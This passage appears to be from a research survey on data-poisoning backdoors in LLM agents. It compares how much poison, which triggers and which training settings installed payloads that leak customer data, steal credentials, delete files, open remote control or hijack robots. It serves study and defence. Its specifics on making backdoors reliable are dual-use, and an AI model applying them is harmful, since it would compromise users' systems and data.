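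Wang and colleagues write that they poisoned 50 percent of the training data in their main experiments, but their main results for ChatGLM3-6B are identical to the last decimal place to those they list under 100 percent when they compare doses. Both labels could be right if 100 percent means one poisoned trajectory for every clean one, which would make half of the combined set poisoned. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that also repeats the operating-system attack, uses this arrangement in its high-dose condition, with 156 poisoned and 156 clean trajectories.

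This reading also fits the false-trigger rate, which was zero in every condition. An agent trained only on poisoned examples would probably have shown the backdoor behavior even without the trigger. If this reading is correct, the estimated counts stay the same, but the real poison rates were about 17, 38 and 50 percent instead of 20, 60 and 100. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* accepts the 50 percent figure and sensibly notes that the attack needed few samples in absolute terms, but that they made up a large part of the training data.

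The repeat of the experiment, on five models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, had much less consistent results. It adjusted all the models' weights because LoRA had failed to install the backdoor in models this small. With 156 poisoned trajectories, every model had an ASR of 100 percent. But in four of the five, the false-trigger rate was between 70 and 100 percent, so those models had mostly learned to run the attacker's program with or without the trigger. With 31 poisoned trajectories and 156 clean ones, the ASR ranged from zero to 90 percent. The model that reached 90 percent had no false triggers, so 31 can be enough without LoRA.

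### Leaking customers' data

Boisvert and colleagues released *Malice in Agentland* in October 2025 and revised it in 2026. Their payload is a tool call that sends private information to an attacker's server. They tested it on τ-Bench's customer-service tasks and WebArena's web-navigation tasks, and in both cases the trigger was in an observation.

For the customer-service agent, they first had a model with 72 billion parameters attempt each of 500 shop-assistance tasks ten times, with GPT-4o playing the customer. They kept the successful attempts, which gave 4,000 clean trajectories. In the poisoned trajectories, the trigger appeared in the result of a tool call, and the agent sent the customer's details away in its next action, then went back to helping the customer.

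For the web agent, they copied step samples from the clean set, inserted the trigger into each copied page and replaced the action with the malicious one. The clean originals stayed in the training data, so the model also saw each poisoned page without the trigger, followed by the normal action. This may help a model learn which part of the page matters, since the trigger is the only difference between the two pages.

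| Setting | Poison count | Poison rate | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, direct poisoning | 40 trajectories | 1% | 0% |
| Customer service, direct poisoning | 80 trajectories | 2% | 1% |
| Customer service, direct poisoning | 100 trajectories | 2.5% | 97% |
| Customer service, direct poisoning | 200 trajectories | 5% | 99.7% |
| Web navigation, direct poisoning | 225 step samples | 0.5% | above zero |
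| Web navigation, direct poisoning | 454 step samples | 1% | 99% |
| Customer service, poisoned environment | 200 trajectories | 5% | 100% |
| Web navigation, poisoned environment | 1,242 step samples | 2.3% | 92% |

In customer service, the attack went from almost never working to almost always working when the team added 20 poisoned trajectories. They ran each agent three times on each of 115 tasks, so an ASR of 1 percent represents three or four leaks. These results are for a 7-billion-parameter model. A 3-billion-parameter model had an ASR of only 47 percent after training on 200 poisoned trajectories.

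In the web tasks, 225 poisoned samples was the smallest number that had any effect, and 454 worked nearly every time. The team ran each of these agents twice on 165 tasks. The attack must go from working rarely to working reliably somewhere between those two counts, but the results don't show whether the change is as sudden as in customer service.

In a discussion of risks, Boisvert and colleagues write that poisoning as little as 2 percent of the data can make an agent leak information more than 80 percent of the time. Poisoning 1 percent was enough to do this with their web data, but poisoning 2 percent of their customer-service data (80 trajectories) gave an ASR of only 1 percent.

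The web attack seems to have needed between 225 and 454 demonstrations of the payload, compared with 100 for the customer-service attack. These are also the numbers of poisoned examples, since each one contains a single malicious action in both settings. The web agent's pages are long, and it made two training passes over its data, while the customer-service agent made five. The web data also contained far more clean examples, but the settings differed in too many other ways to identify that as the cause.

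The choice of trigger can matter more than any of this. In a separate web experiment, Boisvert and colleagues compared a trigger made of ordinary sentences with one of the same length that looked like random identifiers. At a poison rate of 5 percent, or roughly 2,250 samples, the ASR was 98 percent with the ordinary text and 8 percent with the random-looking text. Raising the poison rate to 25 percent increased the ASR of the random-looking trigger to only 59 percent. The team suggests that meaningless strings are harder to learn because they lack the patterns of normal language. The count of 454 therefore applies to one kind of trigger, and a few thousand samples may not be enough for another.

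### Poisoning the environment where agents collect data

The last two rows of the table come from the teacher-and-student experiment, in which the attacker plants text where the teacher collects trajectories.

In the customer-service version, the attacker controlled a tool that the teacher used, and the tool's output contained the planted text. The malicious action appeared in 200 of the 4,000 trajectories that the teacher produced.

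The web version had more stages. Hundreds of agents, each with a different personality, explored websites. After every four steps, up to 40, another model wrote a goal that would explain what the agent had done. A third model then scored how well the actions fitted the goal, and only trajectories with high scores went into the training set. An attacker's page could contribute poison only if an agent visited it, followed the text on it and produced a trajectory that got through both goal-writing and scoring. The final set of 54,000 samples included 1,242 poisoned ones.

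An attacker who poisons the data directly chooses the number of poisoned trajectories, but one who plants text for the teacher to find chooses only where to put it. The number of poisoned trajectories then depends on how often the teacher comes across the text, how readily it follows the planted instructions, and what the filters let through. The attacker's effort is better measured by the number of pages or tools they would have to compromise, which could be small if the agents collecting the data visit the same site many times. Boisvert and colleagues estimate that off-the-shelf screening tools would have left enough poisoned data in both sets for an attack to work.

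The experiments tested only one number of poisoned trajectories in each setting, so they show that 200 and 1,242 were enough, but not whether fewer would have worked. The student models also followed the planted text some of the time before any fine-tuning, and strengthening an existing behavior may take fewer examples than creating a new one.

### A gradual curve and an abrupt one

When the trigger is in the request, the ASR in the experiments of Yang and colleagues rises steadily as the number of poisoned trajectories grows from 5 to 40. In the customer-service experiment of Boisvert and colleagues, it stays near zero up to 80 trajectories and is nearly 100% at 100 trajectories. If the gradual curve is typical, a developer who removes half the poison from a data set makes the agent noticeably safer. If the abrupt curve is typical, the same removal may achieve nothing or may stop the attack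 completely, depending on whether the number of poisoned trajectories left is above or below the threshold.

Chance can't explain these differences. A hundred requests are enough to distinguish 37 percent from 100 percent, and more than 300 runs are easily enough to distinguish 1 percent from 97 percent. The small test sets only make finer details uncertain, such as whether the apparent flat stretch in the shopping results is real.

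Part of the explanation may be that the shopping tests were more varied: customers asked for shoes in many different ways, and the available products differed each time. Some requests may bring out the favouritism after very little training, and others only after much more. If so, the attack would succeed on more groups of requests as the poison count rose, and the average would climb smoothly. The customer-service trigger was the same passage of text every time, and the correct response was always the same tool call. If those tests are all about equally hard, they should switch from failure to success at about the same count.

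The teams' different scoring methods probably exaggerate the contrast, because the customer-service agent had to write exactly the right address. If that address is 20 tokens long, a model that gets each token right 80 percent of the time will write the whole address correctly about 1 percent of the time (0.8^20), and one that gets each token right 99.85 percent of the time will do so 97 percent of the time. The model can therefore improve a lot on individual tokens while its score stays low. But in this example the error rate per token has to fall more than a hundredfold, which is a large improvement from 20 extra trajectories, so strict scoring can't be the whole explanation.

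Before any poisoning, a model may also have been more likely to carry out one payload than the other. A shopping agent already chooses among brands, whereas an agent has a near-zero probability of leaking data before it is trained to do so.

The learning rate may help explain why 40 trajectories were enough for a perfect score in one study and had no effect in the other. Both teams adjusted all the model's weights, but Yang and colleagues used a learning rate five times that of the customer-service experiment. When Souly and colleagues lowered the learning rate in their GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, the number of poisoned examples they needed rose more than fourfold. It is less clear that a higher learning rate would make success rise more steeply as poison is added. In *BadAgent*, the training method did affect how steeply it rose. On the operating-system task, AdaLoRA produced a gradual rise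 from 35 to 85 percent, while QLoRA was at 100 percent throughout.

The most serious weakness is the small number of training runs. A model's result depends partly on chance events in training, such as the order in which it sees the examples, so researchers repeat the training with different random seeds to measure how much the result varies. Yang and colleagues report one model for each poison count. Boisvert and colleagues give margins of error, but in the customer-service experiments these match what one would calculate from repeated tests of a single trained model, so they don't measure variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues averaged five runs, but these seem to have the same limitation. All their ASRs on the operating-system task are exact multiples of 5 percent, whereas on a test set of about 20, an average over five differing runs should often fall between those multiples.

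*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) shows how misleading a single run could be. Its models aren't agents, but the experiments repeat the training with different random seeds at each count of poisoned examples. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the attack began to work detectably at 15 poisoned examples, succeeded about half the time at 19 and passed 90 percent at 23. Results varied widely between seeds from 15 examples until they stabilized at 23. A researcher who trained one model at 17 examples and another at 21 might have seen a sharp rise, a gradual one or even a decline.

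So the customer-service result is best read as one model that failed to learn the backdoor from 80 trajectories and one that learned it from 100. In another pair of runs, the jump might come at 60 or 150. The shopping curve may also be less gradual than it looks. With the trigger in an observation, the ASR rises from 50 to 78 percent between 30 and 40 trajectories, and with one model at each count, that could be a threshold or an unusually good run. Souly and colleagues guarded against such variation in their GPT-3.5-turbo experiments by training five models per point and plotting the median.

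### Old agents and a newer count

The two 2024 studies are early experiments on agents that were weak even without poisoning. After training on clean data, Yang and colleagues' Llama 2 agent solved 11 percent of the operating-system tasks and chose the right action in less than 5 percent of web-navigation steps. The clean trajectories were also short. In AgentInstruct, those for shopping and operating systems average fewer than four steps. Forty poisoned trajectories redirected a 2023 model on a short task, but that is weak evidence of how many a capable agent would need. A better model might learn the rule from fewer examples, or its much longer training might require more.

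More recent work suggests that the number isn't always this low. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 training runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples with hidden tool calls as the payload. The backdoor counted as installed if the ASR was at least 90 percent. No run met that standard with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the training set, and success became common only from about 1,000. Near this threshold, the experiments used four random seeds for each combination of poisoned and clean data.

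That is around ten times the customer-service count of Boisvert and colleagues, although both attacks add a tool call. The model is smaller, and the trigger and training settings, which matter so much in the other studies, may account for much of the gap. In both *SilentCall* and the customer-service experiment, more poison did not make the backdoor stronger once it had been installed.

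## Do behaviours that run over many steps need more poisoned data?

No published experiment varies the length of the attacker's trajectory while keeping the model, trigger, training method and amount of poison the same. The only evidence is indirect, from attacks that try to control an agent for more than one step. Some of these attacks worked with very few demonstrations. Where they failed, the number of steps was only one of several possible reasons.

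### A shopping agent with three triggers

Qiu and colleagues trained WebShop agents to abandon the customer's request and look for the most expensive item. The first trigger is in the request. An agent that reads it takes the first malicious action, which leads to a page containing the second trigger. The second malicious action leads to a page containing the third. The agent should continue only if it has seen every trigger so far in the right order. If one is missing, it should return to normal behaviour.

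The team built the training data by splitting 3,537 expert trajectories into step samples, with a separate set for each of the three steps. They describe the mix as proportions. If these are shares of the 3,537 trajectories, which seems the natural reading, the text models trained on about 13,400 samples.

| Step | Clean samples | Samples with the malicious action | Broken chains, where the agent backs out |
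|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,537 | 1,061 | 0 |
| 2 | 3,537 | 1,061 | 707 |
| 3 | 2,476 | 531 | 502 |
| Total | 9,550 | 2,653 | 1,209 |

About 20 percent of the samples contain a malicious action, and 29 percent are doctored if we count the broken chains. Training made ten passes over this data, so malicious actions came up more than 26,000 times.

The team poisoned four text models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two of them, AgentLM and AgentEvol, had already learned to use WebShop, while Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 were general-purpose models. On 393 test trajectories, every model took the intended malicious action at least 95 percent of the time at each step.

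Qiu and colleagues don't report how often an agent completed all three steps, but the omission matters little for these models. Even Llama 3.1, which had the most failures, would have completed all three on at least 92 percent of tasks if it had seen the same pages when running freely as it did in the tests.

The team tested only three-step chains, and only one data mix for the text models. The experiment therefore shows that about 2,650 malicious samples were enough for a three-step payload, but not that it needs that many, or that it needs more than a one-step payload. The third step had half as many malicious samples as each of the first two and worked about as well, so the first two probably had more than they needed.

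The 1,209 broken chains are meant to teach the agent to stop when a trigger is missing. In a variant of the attack that steered AgentLM towards a certain price range, the agent took the third malicious action in 20 percent of tests where the first two triggers had appeared but the third had not. An attacker who did not mind this could presumably leave out many of the broken chains.

The payload also seems to have been easier than ordinary shopping. After the poisoned training, Llama 3.1 completed only 3 percent of normal WebShop tasks and Qwen3 10 percent, yet both followed the attacker's route almost perfectly. The attack targeted one product, so the agents apparently saw much the same pages every time and could learn what to do on each. A three-step payload that requires the agent to adapt to unfamiliar pages might need more data.

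A fifth model, which read the shop's pages as images, had 3,537 malicious samples for the third step, more than six times as many as the text models. Its success rate at that step is 100 percent in one of the paper's tables and 75 percent in another. If the lower figure is correct, the extra samples didn't make up for the difficulty of recognising the trigger in an image.

### Robots that start the attacker's task but don't finish it

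A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction, and outputs movements of a robot's arm. Researchers can check where an object ends up, so they often judge an attack by whether the robot completed the attacker's whole task.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, attacked four such models in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. The trigger was an extra object in the scene, such as a cup. The attack was meant to make the robot pick up that object and put it on a plate, regardless of its instruction. The team poisoned 1 percent of the demonstrations, which meant replacing five of 500 in the suite that tests spatial relations.

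They compared their method with two earlier attacks, GoBA and BackdoorVLA, the second of which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *AttackVLA*. All three used the same target trajectories and started with the same trigger object. For each attack, the team ran 500 episodes with the trigger and divided them into five stages:

- **Approach:** the gripper comes within 8 centimetres of the object.
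- **Grasp:** both fingers touch it.
- **Lift:** it rises at least 5 centimetres.
- **Release:** the gripper opens and lets go.
- **Stable placement:** the object stays almost still on the plate for 12 consecutive time steps.

An episode counts towards a stage only if it also completed the earlier ones. The results below are for OpenVLA-OFT, one of the four models. Huang and colleagues report some results as losses between stages, so several entries are limits calculated from those losses.

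| Stage | GoBA | BackdoorVLA | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | nearly all | nearly all | nearly all |
| Lift | at least 57% | at least 60% | at least 90% |
| Release | 8–50% | 60% | 90% |
| Stable placement | 8% | 15% | 86% |

With the earlier attacks, the robot nearly always moved towards the attacker's object and often picked it up. GoBA's success rate fell by about 50 percentage points between lifting the object and releasing it, and BackdoorVLA's fell by 45 between releasing it and placing it stably. If the team had scored only the approach, all three attacks would have scored almost perfectly.

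Counting only disruption would also be misleading. In the suite with varied goals, GoBA made OpenVLA-OFT fail its original task in 94 percent of triggered episodes, but the robot completed the attacker's task in only 36 percent.

Huang and colleagues adjusted the trigger object's texture, size and position so that the model attended more to it and less to the object named in the instruction. They also trained separate sets of added weights on the clean and poisoned demonstrations, then merged the weights, so that the many clean examples would interfere less with the few poisoned ones.

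With the new training method and the original trigger object, the attack succeeded in 20 percent of episodes. With ordinary training and the adjusted object, it succeeded in 69 percent, and with both changes it succeeded in 86 percent. All three cases used the same payload and five poisoned demonstrations, so five were enough to teach a complete manipulation task, and most of the improvement came from adjusting the trigger.

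It is less clear why the better trigger helped the robot finish. One explanation is that the robot chooses its movements afresh as new images arrive, so it may follow a weak trigger for the first few choices but later return to the original instruction. Alternatively, the robot may have lacked the skill to put the object down. The better trigger improved the result without extra demonstrations of that skill, which favours the first explanation. But the adjustments also changed the object's size and starting position, which could have made it easier to handle.

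The comparison with the earlier attacks also isn't completely fair. Huang and colleagues started their attack on OpenVLA-OFT from a model that had already learned the ordinary tasks, while the earlier attacks started from a more basic model that had to learn the tasks and the backdoor together. The 20 and 69 percent figures are better evidence of what made the difference, because they come from variants of the team's own method.

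On a physical robot, the team used two poisoned demonstrations alongside 200 clean ones for each of four tasks. The robot completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 triggered trials and failed its original task in 72.

These small counts can't be compared directly with counts for text agents, because each robot demonstration contains a long series of small movements. Tests in the spatial suite allow up to 220 time steps. If each poisoned demonstration lasted 100 steps, five would contain 500 recorded movements. Training also reuses these movements. In the earlier attacks on OpenVLA-OFT, training drew about 400,000 samples, of which roughly 4,000 would have come from the five poisoned demonstrations.

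### Longer robot tasks and larger doses

In LIBERO's suite of longer tasks, Huang and colleagues' attack succeeded in 69 percent of episodes, averaged over the four models, against 80 to 83 percent in the other suites. Only the user's task is longer in that suite. The attacker still wants the robot to pick up one object and put it down, so the lower success rate does not show that longer behaviours are harder to implant.

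BackdoorVLA provides a better test. Li, Zhao and colleagues wanted the robot to carry out a predefined sequence of actions. They picked this sequence at random from the demonstrations in the same suite, so the attacker's sequence was usually longer in the long suite too. They counted a trial as a success only if the robot reproduced the whole sequence.

Li, Zhao and colleagues poisoned 4 percent of the data in their main experiments and used two triggers together, an object in the scene and a phrase in the instruction. Across three models, the attack succeeded in 82 percent of trials in the suite with varied objects and 28 percent in the suite of long tasks. They attribute the low figure mainly to the variety of the long tasks and the small number of demonstrations, so the poisoned examples could not cover every kind of task.

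They also tested three poison rates. If each of their suites had about 500 demonstrations, like the one described above, these rates correspond to roughly 10, 20 and 50 poisoned demonstrations.

| Model and suite | 2% poison | 4% poison | 10% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, varied objects | 92% | 100% | 85% |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 8% | 19% | 49% |
| SpatialVLA, varied objects | 70% | 88% | 78% |
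| SpatialVLA, long tasks | 18% | 21% | 23% |
| π₀-fast, varied objects | 21% | 43% | 81% |
| π₀-fast, long tasks | 44% | 44% | 40% |

The OpenVLA results are the best evidence that a longer behaviour needs more poison. Poisoning of 2 percent was nearly enough for the shorter tasks, but attack success on the long ones was still rising at 10 percent. After 4 percent poisoning, OpenVLA completed 77 percent of ordinary long tasks, so it could carry out long sequences but had not learned the attacker's.

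The other two models don't show the same pattern. SpatialVLA barely improved with more poison, but it completed only 19 percent of ordinary long tasks, so its own ability was probably the limit. π₀-fast showed the reverse pattern, with extra poison helping on the shorter tasks but not the long ones. Its results are also inconsistent, as the paper gives both 43 percent and 57 percent for the varied-objects suite at 4 percent poison.

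Results for the same attack can differ even more between teams. When Huang and colleagues tried BackdoorVLA on OpenVLA with 1 percent poison, it succeeded in 11 percent of episodes on average. Li, Zhao and colleagues got 61 percent with 2 percent poison. Doubling such a small dose might explain the difference, but the teams also used different trigger objects and target behaviours. The finding that earlier attacks rarely finish therefore applies to very small doses in one team's set-up.

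A long payload is probably harder for these robots than for a text agent. The policies that Huang and colleagues describe choose movements from the current images, the instruction and sometimes the arm's position, without a record of past actions. A text agent has its first malicious search and the results in its context. Robots also need physical precision. In the spatial suite, the cup had to end up within about 5 centimetres of the plate's centre, whereas a shopping agent only has to click on the right product.

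In another respect the robots have an advantage, because the trigger object stays in the scene and is the object they have to move. A text agent may have to pursue the attacker's goal across many pages that have nothing to do with the trigger. The amount of poisoned data the robots needed is therefore a poor guide to how much a text agent would need. Both kinds of agent could still tend to start the attacker's task without finishing it, and researchers would miss this unless they let the agent run to the end.

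### Phone agents and single actions

Researchers have also backdoored agents that operate a phone by reading its screen and choosing what to tap, swipe or type. These agents often need many steps to complete a task, but the two main studies score attacks one action at a time.

*Hidden Ghost Hand* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentGhost, a backdoor that inserts one hidden action, such as sending out device information or deleting a folder, into an otherwise normal phone task. The agent is meant to take this action only when the user's request has a certain feature and a certain condition arises during the task, such as a particular earlier action. The team compared each action the agent predicted with the one in a recorded trajectory. An agent built on one 7-billion-parameter model produced exactly the intended malicious action in an average of 99.7 percent of triggered steps.

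Scoring one action makes sense when the payload is one action, but it doesn't show whether an agent on a real phone would go on to finish the user's task after the insertion. In the same experiments, producing the malicious action was easier than behaving normally the rest of the time. A simpler attack that added a fixed sentence to the request had almost the same success rate, but it reduced the agent's accuracy on ordinary steps from 76 to 61 percent.

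The attack worked poorly at poison rates of 0.1 and 1 percent, but succeeded more than 90 percent of the time at 5 percent and above. Cheng and colleagues used 10 percent in their main experiments, which they describe as a random tenth of the steps that met the trigger conditions. Taken literally, this means the other nine tenths of those steps kept the normal action, and it is hard to see how a model could learn a near-perfect rule from that. If they meant a tenth of all steps, they poisoned about 7,500 steps in the larger of their two data sets and 1,500 in the smaller. Either way, the paper doesn't give a count that can be compared with other studies.

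In *AgentRAE*, Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used 5,000 poisoned samples per trigger, or 15,000 in total for the version with three triggers. Each trigger is a small app icon in a phone notification that makes the agent take one particular action. In a separate test with one agent, the attack's success rate rose sharply between 1,000 and 2,000 samples per trigger, passed 91 percent at 2,000 and peaked above 95 percent at 5,000.

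Luo and colleagues imagine an attacker sending several notifications in a row to steer the phone through a sequence of actions. In that design, the amount of poisoned data depends on how many different actions the attacker wants available. A sequence of twenty actions would need no more poisoned data than a sequence of three if both used the same three icons, because the attacker would direct each step live. But Luo and colleagues measured success on separate triggered screens and didn't test whether a whole sequence would work.

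A success rate per action can't be converted into a rate per task without knowing how the failures are distributed. In their measurements, one unpoisoned agent chose the right action in 75 percent of steps but got every step right in only 10 percent of tasks. Tasks average about 15 steps, and if errors were independent, the agent would complete only roughly 1 percent of tasks of that length without a mistake. The errors must have been concentrated in certain tasks, or shorter tasks accounted for most of the successes.

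### Steps, triggers and goals

Several of these experiments changed the trigger but not the length of the payload, and the effects were often very large. In the suite with varied goals, BackdoorVLA controlled OpenVLA in 5 percent of trials when the only trigger was an object and in 100 percent when it was a phrase in the instruction. On the long tasks, the rates were 18 and 47 percent. Switching from an object to a phrase helped on those tasks about as much as raising the poison rate from 4 to 10 percent.

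Luo and colleagues also raised their attack's average success rate from 81 to 92 percent by training the model to tell the trigger icons apart before the main poisoning stage. But in one set of runs, a partial version of this training reduced success from 82 to 74 percent, perhaps because it damaged what the model already knew without teaching it to distinguish the icons well enough.

Dai and colleagues found the same sensitivity in control models that don't use language. Their attack counts as successful if the model outputs a chosen action at a single triggered step. In preliminary experiments with a simulated running robot, the success rate was 92 percent when they put the trigger in one set of three sensor readings and zero when they put it in another.

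Dai and colleagues modified 0.3 percent of trajectories and criticise an earlier attack on the agent's long-term objective for needing 10 percent. The earlier attack poisons the data before training, whereas Dai and colleagues alter a finished model and optimise the trigger as they do so. These differences could explain the entire gap, so it does not show that longer behaviours need more poisoned data.

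Counts from different studies don't support a simple rule about length either. Yang and colleagues redirected a whole shopping trip with 40 poisoned trajectories, while Luo and colleagues needed around 2,000 samples to make each icon reliably trigger a single tap. The longer behaviour needed less poisoned data because its trigger was easy to read and a competent shopping agent could work out most of the later steps itself.

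The problem of sustaining a new goal is harder to isolate. The robot results suggest that it is real, since those robots noticed the trigger and began the right movement. Chain-of-Trigger largely avoids the problem by giving the agent a fresh trigger at each step. Nobody has tested whether the same agents would complete the route if only the first trigger appeared, so it isn't clear how much the later triggers helped.

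The main evidence on whether the number of steps itself matters is one robot model's results on long tasks. Longer behaviours probably need more poisoned data when each step requires a new decision that neither the agent's existing skills nor the page it is viewing would suggest. So far, there is little sign that extra steps require more poisoned data when the payload only changes the agent's goal.

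A direct test would use one agent and one trigger, with payloads of one, three and ten unfamiliar actions. Researchers would train several models at each poison count, let each agent run to the end, and record whether it started the payload and whether it completed it. Repeating the trigger at every step in half the runs would help show whether agents that started the payload but didn't complete it forgot the goal or failed at an action.

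Researchers would also have to decide whether to hold constant the number of poisoned trajectories or the number of malicious step samples. The two designs could give opposite answers, so a convincing study would need both.

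## What do backdoors in reasoning and coding agents require?

The shopping agent that Yang and colleagues backdoored in 2024 wrote a short thought, then an action in plain text, and finished its task in a few steps. By 2026, researchers were attacking agents that reason at length before acting and work through long coding tasks. These agents call tools in a standard structured format, naming a tool and filling in its arguments according to a template. A program called a harness gives the model its instructions and tools and executes its calls. Because harnesses now share much of this format, users can easily swap one model for another, including one that a stranger has fine-tuned and put online.

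In these studies, the attacker usually trains and publishes the whole model, so they can generate as much poisoned data as they like. The harder parts are making the backdoor work on tasks unlike those in training and keeping the model good enough at ordinary work that people choose it.

### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar code

Syros and colleagues poisoned two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. For clean data, they had a larger model from the same family solve coding tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, and kept about 2,400 correct solutions. They then added roughly 600 or 1,200 poisoned trajectories (25 or 50 percent of the number of clean solutions), each with a matching clean copy that lacked the trigger. The full training sets had about 3,600 and 4,800 trajectories, of which about 17 and 25 percent were poisoned.

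They tested three payloads. One deleted the files the agent was working on, one leaked the commands typed on the user's machine, and one opened the machine to remote control. On held-out tasks of the kind used in training, the ASR was between 86 and 100 percent for both amounts of poison. They then planted the trigger in five open-source repositories that the models had not been trained on, and ran each agent 20 times on each repository.

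| Payload | Model | ASR on new repositories, about 600 poisoned | ASR on new repositories, about 1,200 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete files | 4B | 63% | 84% |
| Delete files | 9B | 49% | 94% |
| Leak commands | 4B | 33% | 95% |
| Leak commands | 9B | 58% | 84% |
| Remote control | 4B | 44% | 90% |
| Remote control | 9B | 58% | 89% |

With 600 poisoned trajectories, success depended heavily on the repository. The smaller model deleted the files in every run on one repository and in no run on another. It seems to have learned a rule that it applied only in certain settings, rather than failing at random. When the models attempted a payload, they nearly always wrote it correctly.

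An attacker who tested only on familiar tasks would have thought 600 trajectories were plenty. Many counts from other studies come from tests that closely resemble the training data, so they may be too low for a backdoor that has to work on unfamiliar tasks.

The experiment doesn't show whether the count or the rate made the difference. The number of clean solutions stayed the same, so both rose together, along with the number of matching copies and the total amount of training. False triggers appeared in only one of the 12 combinations of model, payload and dose, at an average of 5 percent, and all of them came from one repository.

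### Transfer between harnesses

The poisoned trajectories used Claude Code's tools, but a victim might run the model in another harness. Syros and colleagues took models trained on the larger dose and tested them in other harnesses without adapting them.

| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 97% | 74% | 37% |
| 9B | 91% | 77% | 63% |

Pi, an open-source harness, has a command-running tool that closely resembles Claude Code's. Codex, OpenAI's harness, requires the model to write the same command in a different form, which the team thinks probably explains the larger drop there. Transfer also varied by repository. In Pi, the smaller model carried out the payload in 85 to 95 percent of runs on four repositories and never on the fifth.

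The team also restricted the backdoor to one harness by requiring, as part of the trigger, that a particular tool be available. With the tool available, the ASR was 63 percent for the smaller model and 95 percent for the larger one. Both rates fell to zero when the team removed the tool or ran the models in Pi. This version needed additional clean examples in which only part of the trigger was present.

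### A trigger in the date

The agents in *SilentCall* had shorter tasks, which were software-engineering conversations with two or three user requests. The trigger was the date in the agent's instructions. Once the date reached a chosen year, the agent made the tool call the user needed and added another that sent the user's credentials to the attacker. The main training set had 6,362 conversations, made up of a clean and a poisoned version of each of 3,181 originals. The two versions differed only in the date and the extra call with its result.

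The team trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, some with an additional round of reinforcement learning. All of them made the malicious call in at least 99.6 percent of tests with the trigger and at most 0.6 percent of tests without it. The reinforcement learning made almost no difference to the attack success rate.

With less poison, the result could depend on chance, even with well over 750 poisoned examples, the smallest number that worked in any run. In one set of four runs, the team used 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples and changed only the random seed. The attack success rates were 23, 89, 99.6 and 99.7 percent, although the training losses were almost identical. An attacker who publishes the model can test several versions and release the best one, but an attacker who can only slip examples into another developer's training data has to accept whatever that run produces.

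In the main tests, the agents' replies never mentioned the extra call, but a monitor that checked tool calls before they ran caught every malicious one. A small classifier screened each call, and a language model then read the conversation to judge the calls rated most dangerous. The monitor also flagged 1.73 percent of legitimate calls. At that rate, a coding agent that made 50 harmless calls per task would average nearly one false alarm per task. All the malicious calls carried the same payload, so the perfect detection rate doesn't show how well the monitor would catch other payloads.

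### Reasoning in the poisoned examples

Each poisoned coding example normally included written reasoning that led from the trigger to the payload. Syros and colleagues removed this reasoning from the examples for the command-leaking payload, again using the larger dose. On the new repositories, the ASR fell from 95 to 1 percent for the smaller model and from 84 percent to zero for the larger one. On familiar tasks, the smaller model also almost stopped carrying out the payload, but the larger one still did so 61 percent of the time.

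A likely reason is that a reasoning model writes its thoughts before it chooses an action, and ordinary thoughts about a coding task make a malicious command very unlikely. If the poisoned examples include reasoning that leads to the command, the model learns to write thoughts that make the command likely.

*SilentCall* reached its high ASR with reasoning models without adding explicit reasoning about the trigger. However, its test conversations came from the same source as its training data. The larger coding model also kept much of its backdoor in that setting, so the two results are compatible. Syros and colleagues also cite work on backdoored models whose written reasoning looked entirely benign, so explicit reasoning about the trigger may not always be necessary.

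Poisoning only the reasoning had much less effect on what a model ended up doing. In *Reasoning Introduces New Poisoning Attacks Yet Makes Them More Complicated*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems. In their poisoned examples, the reasoning drifted from one problem to an unrelated one, but the question and the final answer stayed clean. A few dozen of these examples had no effect. With a few hundred, the model's reasoning drifted in 64 percent of tests, but its answer changed in only 14 percent.

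Foerster and colleagues suggest that the model often corrected itself and that its answers didn't always depend on its written reasoning, which they see as an emerging kind of robustness. But their poisoned examples also trained the model to end with the right answer, so it is not very surprising that it usually did. The result is weak evidence about attacks like the one on coding agents, in which the reasoning and the action are both malicious.

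### The cost to ordinary skill

Fine-tuning on the poisoned set made the coding agents worse at their normal work. Syros and colleagues measured this on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real bugs reported in open-source software. They then briefly trained the models with reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 coding tasks.

| Model | Stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | ASR |
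|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| 4B | After poisoned fine-tuning | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4B | After reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9B | Original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9B | After poisoned fine-tuning | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9B | After reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

The smaller model scored higher than the original on one benchmark and slightly lower on the other, and its backdoor still had an attack success rate of 96.2 percent. A clean model might have gained just as much from the same training, but the team didn't train one for comparison.

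Syros and colleagues write that reinforcement learning recovered most or all of the lost skill. For the larger model, that is true only when excluding runs that hit the time limit. Poisoned fine-tuning had raised the number of those runs on SWE-bench Verified from 46 to 92. Someone using the agent would still notice that it often failed to finish in time.

It isn't clear that the poison caused the loss, because the team compared the poisoned models with the originals rather than with models fine-tuned only on clean data. They cite earlier work in which clean fine-tuning lowered small coding models' scores by about five points, and their own models dropped five to seven points.

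*SilentCall* includes the missing comparison with models trained only on clean data. Averaged over 18 benchmarks, its 4-billion-parameter model scored 52.1 before training, 44.9 after training on the clean half of the data and 45.5 after training on both halves. The 8-billion-parameter model scored between 55 and 56 in all three cases. The smaller model's average drop therefore came from fine-tuning, and the poison did not add to it.

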